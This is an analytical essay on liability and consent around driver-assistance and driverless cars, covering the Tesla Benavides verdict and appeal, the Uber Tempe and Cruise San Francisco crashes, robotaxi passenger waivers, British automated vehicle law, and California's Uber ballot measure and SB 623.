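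Tesla also had data on how well McGee kept the promise. In three months of ownership he had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut itself off because he was inattentive. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and resuming Autopilot. He had already had one strikeout on the final drive. Tesla recorded this but gave him no extra training and did not significantly restrict his use. By April, this record was much better evidence of how he would drive than anything he had accepted on a touchscreen.

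### From $129 million to $243 million

Benavides's estate and Angulo settled with McGee and sued Tesla. Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to dismiss their claims before trial, arguing that McGee alone caused the crash. In June 2025 she ruled that an injury can have several legal causes, and that McGee's admission of fault did not make him the only cause.

The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective because it worked on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep drivers attentive, and failed to warn or brake. They could point to a finding by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, that the name "Autopilot" was misleading. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. The plaintiffs' case on causation was weaker. Both their expert witnesses conceded that McGee might have looked for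 his phone and crashed even without Autopilot, and one had no study showing that the name or the Autosteer message confused people.

In August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, of which $70 million was for Angulo and $59 million for Benavides's death. Tesla's share of each amount was:

- Angulo: 33% of $70 million = $23.10 million
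- Benavides: 33% of $59 million = $19.47 million
- Total: 33% of $129 million = $42.57 million

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others. That brought the total damages against Tesla to $242.57 million, usually rounded to $243 million.

McGee's share was the other $86.43 million. Florida law generally makes each party pay only for its own share of the fault, so the plaintiffs could not collect that money from Tesla. If McGee settled for less, the plaintiffs lost the difference, unless the punitive damages make up for it.

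The same percentages would have produced a very different result if McGee had been the plaintiff. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that in most states a driver who was mostly at fault would collect nothing. Suppose the driver and a bystander each had $10 million in damages. In those states Tesla would owe the bystander $3.3 million and the driver nothing, even though the defect and Tesla's share of the fault were the same. Most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers, so this verdict is a poor guide to what their families could recover.

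### Why McGee's acceptance did not bind the people he hit

Benavides and Angulo had no agreement with Tesla, and McGee had no authority to make one for them. Assumption of risk would not have helped Tesla either. Someone who stands beside a parked car may accept the ordinary risks of traffic, but hardly the risk that a passing driver is relying too heavily on a lane-keeping system. McGee's carelessness was not attributed to Benavides and Angulo, and the jury assigned them no fault.

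Tesla used McGee's acceptance of responsibility as evidence of his fault, and did not claim that the victims had consented. Using it this way was partly fair, because a driver who has repeatedly agreed to watch the road, and who admits he knew this was his job, deserves more blame than one who was never told. His acceptance probably helps explain why the jury assigned him twice Tesla's share of the fault.

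It was less persuasive on the claim that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. Florida law requires no warning about a danger that is obvious or that the user already knows, and Tesla argued that every driver knows the danger of not watching the road. Bloom thought the question was instead whether drivers knew the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and she held that reasonable people could disagree about how obvious that danger was. A driver can sincerely accept a duty to watch the road without understanding what happens when he relies on the car for a few seconds.

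Tesla also relied on a Florida rule that an inadequate warning cannot be the legal cause of an injury if the person it was meant for never read it. The owner's manual, available on the car's touchscreen, warned that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver. McGee never read it. The plaintiffs replied that the electronic manual was hard to access and that the car's own alerts were also inadequate. If Tesla is right, a driver's failure to read a warning can defeat a bystander's claim that the warning was inadequate, even though the bystander had no chance to read it. The claim that the car was badly designed would survive because it does not depend on what the driver read.

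A driver's acceptance of responsibility can also cost bystanders money, even though it doesn't bind them. The more fault a jury assigns to the driver, the less the carmaker owes. In this case, every ten percentage points of fault moved from Tesla to McGee would have cut Tesla's compensatory damages by $12.9 million. A bystander loses nothing if the driver is rich or well insured, but few drivers could pay McGee's $86 million share. Tesla can legitimately use the acceptance to show what McGee knew, but using it to argue that Benavides's family should go without compensation would be liability laundering.

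### The arguments on appeal

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. In February 2026 she refused, holding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Business groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs supporting Tesla that July, Electrek reported.

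They mainly argue that McGee's recklessness was the whole cause. He was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, and Tesla says that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. That claim is a good answer to the complaint that the car should have braked. But the accelerator matters less than it may seem, because both sides agreed that McGee had pressed it no more than 20 percent of the way and that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree. In a Texas crash that killed a 76-year-old woman in her home, by contrast, federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the pedal all the way down (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

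Tesla's supporters also deny that a carmaker has any duty to add features that its competitors lack. By Tesla's count, more than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019. Only one, a Cadillac with a hands-free system, restricted the roads where it worked, and only four cars used cameras to check that the driver was watching. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber calls the verdict an "innovation tax" and argues that Tesla could have avoided this liability by leaving Autopilot out, even though such features may save thousands of lives. If carmakers omit such features in response, the verdict could make roads more dangerous.

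This argument is flawed because the missing safeguards were meant to control a risk that Autopilot itself may create by making drivers complacent. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers better. Tesla maintains that the car safety regulator rejected that advice. But Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was not for roads like Card Sound Road, and the company let drivers use it there anyway. It relied entirely on drivers to keep their promise, even though it knew that McGee often didn't.

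The punitive damages look harder to defend. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, argues that this rules out punishing a company that met industry standards, tried to reduce misuse and bore less of the fault than the driver. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. The person killed in that crash was the driver, but this difference may not help the plaintiffs much, since punitive damages depend mainly on how badly the company behaved. According to the defence law firm WSHB, Bloom let the jury consider punitive damages because of Tesla's marketing, combined with its design choices and warnings.

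A separate dispute concerns the amount of punitive damages. Florida caps them at three times compensatory damages, and Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. The Chamber says the cap should be based on Tesla's share, which would limit punitive damages to $127.71 million. It notes that under Bloom's method, a company with 1 percent of the fault for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. The two sides also disagree about a pre-trial agreement limiting punitive damages, which Tesla read as using the smaller base (Michigan Public (2025)). Tesla also argues that the US Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one ratio of punitive to compensatory damages in this case.

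| Outcome | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment upheld | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| No punitive damages | $42.57m | $0 | $42.57m |
| No punitive damages, and losses cut to $69 million as Tesla asks | $22.77m | $0 | $22.77m |

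Even under the last outcome, Tesla would have to pay people who never accepted its terms. It would avoid compensating them only if a ruling found that the car was not defective or that McGee alone caused the crash. The Eleventh Circuit does not seem to have decided the appeal as of early December 2026. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) case page lists it as pending, though the latest entry is from July.

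Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial. It has since settled other cases, including one in June 2026 over a pedestrian's death involving Full Self-Driving. In September it settled a suit over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California with Autopilot on, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*, 2026). The judge had allowed a claim that Tesla misled drivers about what Autopilot could do, which might have tested how much weight a driver's acceptance of responsibility carries when the company's own publicity contradicts it. Tesla settled before a jury could hear the claim, and the terms are confidential.

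## Driverless car trials on public roads

Pedestrians and cyclists have not agreed to the driverless car trials on the streets they use, and many do not know the trials are under way. Developers rely instead on permission from a state or city. In Arizona, a company could get that permission without applying for it.

### Tempe, 2018

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, opened the state's roads to automated cars by executive order in August 2015. The order let companies test a car with nobody in it, as long as someone elsewhere could direct its movements if necessary. Uber moved test cars to Arizona in December 2016, after California revoked their registrations because the company had refused to apply for a permit. On 1 March 2018, a second order required companies that tested empty cars to declare in writing that they met a few basic conditions. The state had no process for checking these declarations.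 Uber did not submit one because it always had an operator in the car.

Seventeen days later, one of Uber's cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe at about 10 p.m. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at 45 miles per hour. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. She was crossing outside a crosswalk, and Uber's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported from the investigation.

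By the time the system detected that a collision was imminent, it could not brake hard enough to prevent one. Uber had designed it not to use emergency braking if that would only soften the crash, and had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. Uber relied on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who was looking at her phone. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

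The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed several contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by drugs. When Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg.

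Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, on secret terms. The local prosecutor had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign and passed the criminal case to another county. According to Jones Day (2019), a law firm, that county's attorney concluded in March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, without explaining why. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

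Herzberg's husband and daughter also brought a $10 million claim against the city of Tempe, which had laid a brick path across the median that seemed to invite people to cross there. Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but when the NTSB issued its report twenty months later, other developers could still test in the state as Uber had.

Arizona's permission therefore did not release Uber from liability. Uber paid the family a settlement, so no court ruled on whether the state's approval counted in Uber's favour. The NTSB's findings would have been little help to the family at a trial, since federal law bars NTSB reports from civil suits for damages.

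### The moral crumple zone

Vasquez was in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people blame the human closest to an automated system for failures over which that person had little control. That person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions for which they had little practice.

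The idea fits Tempe only in part. Vasquez had more control than Elish's typical operator. Her brake pedal worked, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard. But the NTSB also called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Uber had made complacency more dangerous in autumn 2017, when it replaced two-person crews with a single operator so that it could run more cars. A company that assigns one person to watch a machine that rarely needs help can foresee that the person's attention will lapse.

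Elish's idea is about blame, but blame and payment fell on different parties in Tempe, where Vasquez was convicted and Uber paid the family. American law generally makes employers pay for their employees' negligence at work, so the family did not have to seek compensation from a test driver. George McGee had no employer to pay for his negligence, and in the Benavides case his share of the fault reduced what his victims could collect from Tesla. A human driver can protect a developer's money as well as its reputation, mainly when the driver is a customer.

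### San Francisco, 2023

California regulated driverless cars much more closely, but it gave its cities no veto. The state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to test and deploy the cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers. On 10 August 2023 the commission voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Waymo belongs to Google's parent company, and Cruise then belonged mostly to General Motors.

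City officials opposed the expansion. The fire department had recorded 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work. Residents spoke for hours at the hearing, but the commission did not need their agreement or the city's. One of the three commissioners in favour was a former Cruise lawyer.

There is a reasonable case for leaving this to the state, since cars cross city limits and a few loud opponents could keep a safer technology off the road through a patchwork of local bans. The arrangement remains in place, and when Waymo wanted to serve more of California in January 2026, it asked the commission's staff to approve its passenger safety plan and cited the DMV's approval of the new territory (Waymo, *Advice Letter Summary Form*, 2026).

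On 2 October 2023, less than eight weeks after the vote, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in downtown San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then wrongly classified the crash as a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet beneath it.

Cruise met regulators the next day. The DMV said that Cruise had shown it a video ending at the car's first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later found that employees had tried to show the full version over a poor internet connection. They did not mention the dragging aloud because they meant to rely on the video to show it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to the federal car safety regulator.

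The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal regulator, $500,000 as a criminal fine for a false report, and $112,500 to the state commission. None of this $2.1 million compensated the injured woman, who settled with Cruise separately, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million.

California needed to know the facts to use its power to withdraw permission, and it relied on Cruise, the company it was supervising, to provide them. A regulator who has seen half a video, much like a user who has not read the terms, is deciding without all the relevant information. The state had never agreed that Cruise could injure people without paying them, so the woman's claim did not depend on what Cruise told the DMV.

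### What passengers accept

Unlike pedestrians, passengers make an agreement with the developer. Motional, a developer controlled by Hyundai, offers rides through Uber's app, and passengers must accept Motional's *Liability Waiver for Rides* to take one.

The assumption of risk clause covers serious injury and death. Motional lists weather, road conditions, other motorists and the passenger's own conduct as possible causes, but not a mistake by the driving system, the danger that distinguishes this ride from one in an ordinary taxi. The omission weakens the defence where Motional would most need it. Motional was franker in what appears to be an older waiver for free rides, where it asked passengers to consent to a "pre-production, prototype vehicle" not yet certified to federal safety standards.

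The indemnity goes further by having passengers promise to cover claims and legal fees arising out of "the Services and any use thereof", with no exception for Motional's own mistakes. Read literally, it means Motional could pass the bill for hitting a cyclist to a passenger who was reading in the back seat. A court might well refuse to enforce that, since American courts generally expect a promise to cover another party's negligence to be explicit.

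Motional then caps what it owes a passenger at the amount paid for the ride. The cap does not apply to gross negligence, reckless or intentional misconduct, or injuries caused by a design defect in the vehicle. The last exception matters because a court could treat a bad decision by the software as a design defect, but it would not help a passenger hurt by careless maintenance. If that passenger had paid a $15 fare and suffered a $300,000 injury, they would get $15. Rides were free under the older waiver, so the cap was zero.

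A separate release covers harm done by other people, such as another driver, and the arbitration clause comes from Uber's *U.S. Terms of Use*. Anyone who presses "I accept" also confirms giving Motional a "complete and unconditional release of all liability" as far as the law allows. This release is broader than the earlier clauses, which contain exceptions, and a passenger who took it literally might never make a valid claim.

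In terms dated October 2023, Waymo (2023) also caps its liability at the fare, but it exempts injuries caused by its own negligence or by a defect. This protects an injured passenger much more than Motional's terms do. The exemption shrinks to the extent that a third party's conduct caused the injury, which could matter a lot in a crash with another car. Waymo also makes the person who books the ride responsible for getting guests to agree to the terms, and guests may be surprised to learn that they have agreed to arbitration.

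Tesla's rides in California have a safety driver at the wheel. Rides elsewhere are "conducted autonomously", according to a customer notice quoted in Reuters' *Tesla updates robotaxi users about chauffeur-style service in California, Business Insider reports* (2025). For rides with a driver, Tesla's *FSD (Supervised) Rideshare Terms of Service* cap the company's liability, with no stated exception for injury. Slashdot quoted a similar cap from Tesla's 2025 terms for driverless rides. Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules* also make passengers responsible for a collision or injury that results from loading the car beyond 800 pounds. For three people, that limit is about 267 pounds each including luggage, so a rider could exceed it without realising.

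Another developer, Avride, asks passengers to accept all risks of injury and death. It does let families bring claims over a death in court.

| Company | Most it will pay an injured passenger | Passenger's indemnity | Where disputes go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motional | The fare, except for gross negligence, worse misconduct or a design defect | Anything connected with the ride | Arbitration under Uber's terms |
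| Waymo | No cap on injuries caused by its negligence or a defect | Broad, but excludes injuries its service caused unless the passenger or a guest was at fault | Arbitration, unless the passenger opts out within 30 days |
| Tesla, with a safety driver | The fare or $100, whichever is greater | None | Arbitration, unless the passenger opts out within 30 days |
| Avride | $100 | Misuse, negligence, and the acts or claims of companions, unless Avride was grossly negligent | Arbitration, except for some claims, including those over a death |

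Waymo and Tesla also disagree about when to ask for consent. In a 2026 filing that Electrek published, Tesla opposed Waymo's proposal that California require a passenger's consent before every trip in a car with Level 2 automation. Tesla supports advance notice and says customers already learn about the system when they sign up. Waymo's driverless cars are not Level 2, so the proposal would burden Tesla but not Waymo. The proposal is still a good idea, because a person about to get into a car can make a real decision about that ride.

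### What a city permit adds

Seattle requires developers to get a permit before they test automated cars on its streets. The conditions of the Seattle Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit* include a trained human driver ready to take control, proof of insurance and reports of collisions. The developer must also indemnify the city, so if a test car injured someone who then sued Seattle for allowing the trial, the developer would have to cover the city's costs.

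This is a sensible bargain. The developer gets to use the city's streets and, in return, taxpayers do not pay for its mistakes. Tempe would have wanted such a promise when Herzberg's family brought their claim, although Uber might have argued that the city was at fault for a badly designed median.

A pedestrian gains little from the indemnity but more from the insurance requirement, which makes it more likely that money will be available. California and Washington both require companies testing automated cars to carry $5 million of insurance. The passenger's contract doesn't change a pedestrian's rights.

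Seattle's permit also covers less than its name suggests. In mid-2026 the department listed two permit holders, Amazon's Zoox, which was testing intermittently, and Nvidia, which had suspended testing. Waymo needed no permit because people were driving its cars manually to collect data, and Tesla needed none because the city does not require one for Level 2 systems. Autopilot, the system in the Benavides crash, was also Level 2. The need for a permit depends on whether the company describes the software or the human as the driver, even though a pedestrian's risk depends on how well the two work together.

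### Whether safer cars should pay less

The main argument for road trials is that human drivers kill many people. In testimony to the Senate after the Tempe investigation, the NTSB noted that 36,560 people died in crashes on American roads in 2018, and that human error caused the large majority of those deaths. Automation could reduce that number significantly, and developers cannot learn how a car performs on real streets without eventually driving it on them.

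Waymo has good evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers. In a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with the number expected from human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists. They also had 85 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, although such crashes are rare and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 99 percent. The study covers too few miles to support firm conclusions about deaths alone, since human drivers kill a little over one person per 100 million miles.

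The researchers worked for Waymo, but outsiders can check the crash count because the company has to report its crashes to the federal regulator. Deciding which human drivers to compare Waymo with is harder, because police never hear about many minor crashes. Even with a generous allowance for error, the reduction in pedestrian injuries is large.

This changes the position of bystanders somewhat, because they benefit from a car that is less likely to hit them. That benefit is a strong reason to permit Waymo's service. But Waymo's safety record is weak evidence about the safety of a newcomer's prototype, and a developer should not be able to rely on another company's record when it asks for permission.

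Greater safety is also a weak reason to make the remaining victims bear their own losses. If human drivers would have injured 100 pedestrians, with average losses of $500,000, Waymo's figures imply that its cars would injure eight. Paying those eight in full would cost $4 million, compared with total losses of $50 million from human driving. Safer driving therefore reduces the company's liability even without a legal shield. A 2024 study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found the same pattern in insurance data. Waymo's cars led to two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers.

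The developers' better argument is that human drivers rarely pay the full cost of the injuries they cause. California requires them to carry only $30,000 of cover for one person's injuries. If each of the 100 drivers paid only that, the victims would collect $3 million. The robotaxi company would pay $4 million despite injuring 92 fewer people, and this higher cost could slow the spread of a safer product. But the unfairness arises because human drivers pay too little, so California could reduce it by raising the minimum insurance, without asking the eight pedestrians to give up anything.

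### Insurers pay first in Britain

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires a car's insurer to compensate people injured in an accident that the car causes while driving itself. The injured do not have to prove that anyone was negligent or that the software was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

Under the Act, a court can reduce the payment if the injured person was partly at fault, as it might have done for Herzberg. An insurer can also refuse to compensate an owner who tampered with the software or knowingly skipped a safety-critical update. Otherwise, no contract can limit or exclude what the insurer owes, so a waiver like Motional's would not affect it. Policy limits do not usually reduce an injured pedestrian's compensation either, because British drivers must carry unlimited cover for injuries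 to other people.

The regime applies only to cars that the government recognises as able to drive themselves. A prototype with a safety driver, like Uber's in Tempe, would probably fall outside it, and its victims would claim under ordinary motor insurance. Insurers pass their costs on to car owners through premiums. Anyone trying to recover money from a manufacturer will have to prove a software defect under a 1987 product liability law that Parliament wrote mainly for physical goods.

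The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company that wants to put a self-driving car on the road to become the car's "authorised self-driving entity" and take responsibility for how it drives. The car must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat cannot be punished for offences such as running a red light, but still has duties such as taking over when the car properly asks. If nobody in the car has this role, a licensed operator has its own duties. This is close to the reverse of a moral crumple zone, because the company is assigned responsibility before anything goes wrong.

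Parliament also anticipated the problems that arose in San Francisco. A company commits an offence if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds information they need, and the penalties are heavier if someone then dies or is seriously injured. The government needs the local licensing authority's consent to permit pilot services that resemble taxis. This gives a city a say over permission without affecting an injured person's claim. The government plans to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

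### American proposals

Congress has not passed anything similar. Under existing federal law, meeting a federal safety standard does not exempt a carmaker from liability under state common law. In 2018 a Senate bill on driverless cars stalled partly over whether companies could force injured people into arbitration. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the House of Representatives, would make developers prepare a documented case that their cars are safe and would restrict the rules states can set for how those cars perform. It mainly concerns permission and would not create a British-style right to payment from an insurer.

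Michigan has required carmakers that run certain driverless fleets to accept liability when the driving system is at fault, as a condition of operating them. This is the opposite of Motional's waiver. In California, a law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The notices help regulators but do not compensate anyone. Uber, which sells rides in other developers' driverless cars, has campaigned in California to limit lawsuits over crashes.

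## Two California ballot initiatives, from Uber and from OpenAI

Uber campaigned to limit crash lawsuits in California mainly through a ballot initiative, a law that supporters propose by petition and put to voters. OpenAI backed a separate initiative on children's use of chatbots. An election seems a better way to get public agreement than terms of service, because voters can hear both sides and can refuse without losing a service. But the sponsors dropped both proposals in 2026, before a vote.

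### How an initiative reaches the ballot

California has had ballot initiatives since 1911. A proponent sends a draft to the state attorney general, who writes an official title and summary. The proponent then has six months to collect signatures from registered voters. For the November 2026 election, an ordinary statute needed 546,651 signatures and a constitutional amendment needed 874,641. Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025) report in *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* that 401 of 2,152 proposals have reached the ballot and that voters have passed 35 percent of those. About 140 proposals have therefore passed, or one in fifteen of all those proposed.

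Legislators need voters' approval to amend a statute that voters have passed, unless the initiative lets them act alone, usually by a supermajority. Changing a constitutional amendment always takes another statewide vote. These rules stop politicians from undoing what the public decided, but they are a drawback in a law about AI, because a mistake could take years to correct while the products change every few months.

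For about a decade, proponents have also been able to withdraw a measure after collecting enough signatures, up until the secretary of state certifies it for the ballot 131 days before the election (25 June in 2026). Legislators who fear a measure can therefore offer a milder statute, and the proponents can accept it and save the cost of a campaign. The news site CalMatters describes this as "a dance that happens every election cycle". Only the official proponents can withdraw a measure, and the people who signed the petition have no say. Uber's measure had two proponents, John Moffatt and Kurt Oneto, according to the California Secretary of State (2026).

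### A $100,000 settlement under Uber's measure

Oneto, a lawyer, filed the final text in November 2025 as a *Request for Title and Summary for Proposed Initiative Constitutional Amendment*. Most people seeking compensation after a car crash hire a lawyer for a contingency fee, a share of the money that the client owes only if the case succeeds. For these clients, the measure would have banned any fee that left them with less than 75 percent of the "total amount recovered".

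The total amount recovered is the settlement minus the cost of bringing the case, such as court fees and expert reports. Medical bills do not reduce it. Suppose a crash victim settles for $100,000, the case cost $10,000 to prepare, and the victim owes $30,000 to a clinic that provided treatment on a medical lien, meaning it agreed to wait for its money until the case ended. The total amount recovered is $90,000, and the victim must keep $67,500 of it, which leaves at most $22,500 for the lawyer. A fee of one third, close to the common rate in the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-022* (2025), would have been $30,000.

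The wording left some doubt about whether the client had to retain the $67,500 before or after paying the clinic.

| | Fee of one third | Uber's cap, before the clinic's bill | Uber's cap, after the clinic's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case costs | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Lawyer | $30,000 | $22,500 | $0 |
| Clinic | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Client | $30,000 | $37,500 | $60,000 |

Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that opposed the measure, read it as taking medical bills out of the lawyer's quarter, as in the last column. The client looks best off under that reading, but no lawyer would take the case. The milder reading fits the text better. The measure required each contract to state how the client and the lawyer would split the total, with no share for a clinic, and money that pays off a client's debt still benefits the client. However, "retaining" is an odd word for money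 that goes straight to a clinic. California's limit on fees in medical malpractice cases avoids the problem by capping what the lawyer takes.

In CalMatters' *Uber ballot initiative sparks showdown with lawyers, doctors* (2026), Nora Engstrom, a Stanford law professor who opposed the measure, asked why Uber's lawyers had not written a clear exception for medical bills. A lawyer who misjudged the rule would have lost the whole fee and committed a misdemeanour. Even slight doubt about the rule could have deterred lawyers from taking clients with large medical bills.

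On the milder reading, the cap would have helped clients with easy cases and hurt those with hard ones. Suppose a lawyer needs $300 an hour to cover salaries, rent and the cases that bring in no fee. If the $100,000 settlement takes 20 hours of work, the lawyer needs $6,000 and would still take the case for $22,500 instead of $30,000, so the client keeps $7,500 more. If it takes 90 hours, the lawyer needs $27,000, which the $30,000 fee covers but the $22,500 fee does not, and the victim may find nobody to bring the claim. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the legislature and has no stake in the outcome, expected lawyers to decline some cases for this reason.

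### Limits on medical costs

The second half of the measure limited what a victim could recover for medical care. For most unpaid bills, the limit was 125 percent of what Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, would pay for the same treatment. Victims also had to show that the care was necessary by clear and convincing evidence, which is a higher standard than usual.

If Medicare would have paid $8,000 for the treatment in the example, the victim could recover only $10,000 of the clinic's $30,000 bill. The measure didn't cancel the other $20,000, so the victim could still owe it. The limit would also have lowered settlements, since insurers offer roughly what they expect to lose in court. If the settlement fell by $20,000 to $80,000, the lawyer could take at most $17,500. The client would receive $52,500 and have $22,500 left after paying the clinic in full, which is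 $7,500 less than without the measure. The measure would leave the client with more money only if the clinic accepted a much smaller payment. Some clinics might have done that, but others might have stopped treating people on liens.

### Uber's case and the robotaxi objection

Uber argued that lawyers were taking too much of their clients' money. According to the measure's findings, the average car crash settlement is under $30,000, only about 1 percent of cases go to trial, and lawyers often take a third and sometimes nearly half. Some lawyers, also according to the findings, send clients to expensive clinics because larger bills lead to larger settlements and fees. If the case fails, the client owes the clinic. Even the Consumer Attorneys of California, the trial lawyers' group that fought Uber, later acknowledged that bills for treatment on a lien can be significantly higher than usual.

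Consumer Watchdog suspected that Uber had another motive, its plan to put 20,000 driverless cars on the road over six years with the developer Nuro, starting in the San Francisco Bay Area. The measure covered any accident "associated with the ownership, operation, maintenance, or use of an automobile". This would include a pedestrian's claim that defective driving software caused a crash, whether the car was Uber's, Waymo's or Tesla's.

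Uber spokesperson Zahid Arab told Axios (*Uber-backed ballot measure sparks car crash payout debate*) that it was "simply wrong" to call the measure a shield for robotaxis, because it did not change anyone's right to sue. He added that it affected only how people divided settlement money. Arab's first point is correct, since the measure gave developers no immunity and treated careless human drivers the same way. But he was wrong about settlements, because the measure's limits on medical costs also reduced how much money there was to divide.

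The fee cap would probably have protected developers more than it protected ordinary drivers. A claim that a human driver ran a red light may need a police report and a few phone calls, while a claim about driving software needs engineers and data from the car, and involves a fight over trade secrets. The measure let a winning lawyer recover the engineers' fees before the split, but allowed nothing extra for hundreds of additional hours of work or the risk of losing. According to the official summary, the measure placed no limit on what defendants could pay their own lawyers.

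### The bargain of June 2026

The Consumer Attorneys responded with an initiative to increase Uber's liability for sexual misconduct against passengers and drivers. Supporters of both measures collected enough signatures. Uber allocated $78 million to its campaign, and the lawyers raised about $77 million. The two sides had spent more than $50 million on television advertising by late June, according to a news report that Senator Tom Umberg's office reposted.

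The two sides announced a deal a week before the withdrawal deadline. Its terms went into Senate Bill 623, which both sponsored. The Assembly passed the bill 75 to 0 on 25 June, as LegiScan's *CA SB623* (2026) records. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that day, and the proponents withdrew Uber's initiative.

| | Uber's measure | SB 623 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims covered | All car crashes | Claims against ride-hailing companies and their drivers, for crashes from 2027 |
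| Lawyer's fee | Client keeps at least 75 percent | No limit |
| Limit on unpaid medical bills | Usually 125 percent of Medicare's rate | For treatment on a lien, the 70th percentile of local charges |
| The rest of the bill | The victim may still owe it | Void |
| How to change it | Another statewide vote | An ordinary bill |

SB 623 is much better for crash victims than the measure it replaced. Its limit, set at the 70th percentile of what clinics charge, is far more generous than the earlier one based on Medicare, and victims do not owe the excess. Uber also agreed to check its drivers' backgrounds every year. Jamie Court, the president of Consumer Watchdog, told CalMatters that the bill "doesn't do harm to the average Uber rider (who has health insurance)".

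The limit on medical damages might hurt people without insurance, as Court notes. They depend more on clinics that treat them on a lien, and a clinic that charges more than the limit may turn them away. A court can allow a higher amount for rare or highly specialised treatment, but a victim who asks for it and loses must pay the other side's legal fees. The limit also applies to a pedestrian who has no contract with Uber but is hit by an Uber driver. The trial lawyers represented victims in the negotiations, but they also had their own interests. The deal dropped the limit on lawyers' fees and kept a limit on victims' medical damages.

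SB 623 allows ride-hailing companies to match women passengers with women drivers on request, despite California's civil rights law, and the permission applies even to suits filed before the bill passed. Anyone already suing Uber over such matching could lose their claim through a deal they had no part in. The public also had little time to object to the deal. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *S.B. No. 623 Umberg & Papan. Automobile accidents* (2026), written two days before the vote, reported no known opposition but warned that the deal was so recent that some might yet emerge.

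The bill does less for driverless cars than Uber's measure would have done. It protects a "network company", a term that covers ride-hailing businesses connecting passengers with drivers who use their own cars. Waymo owns or leases its fleet, so it seems to fall outside this term. Uber qualifies because of its ordinary business and could argue that the limit also covers claims against it over driverless rides. Takhar (2026), in *SB 623*, describes the bill as applying to accidents involving companies such as Uber and Lyft, which does not settle whether driverless rides are covered.

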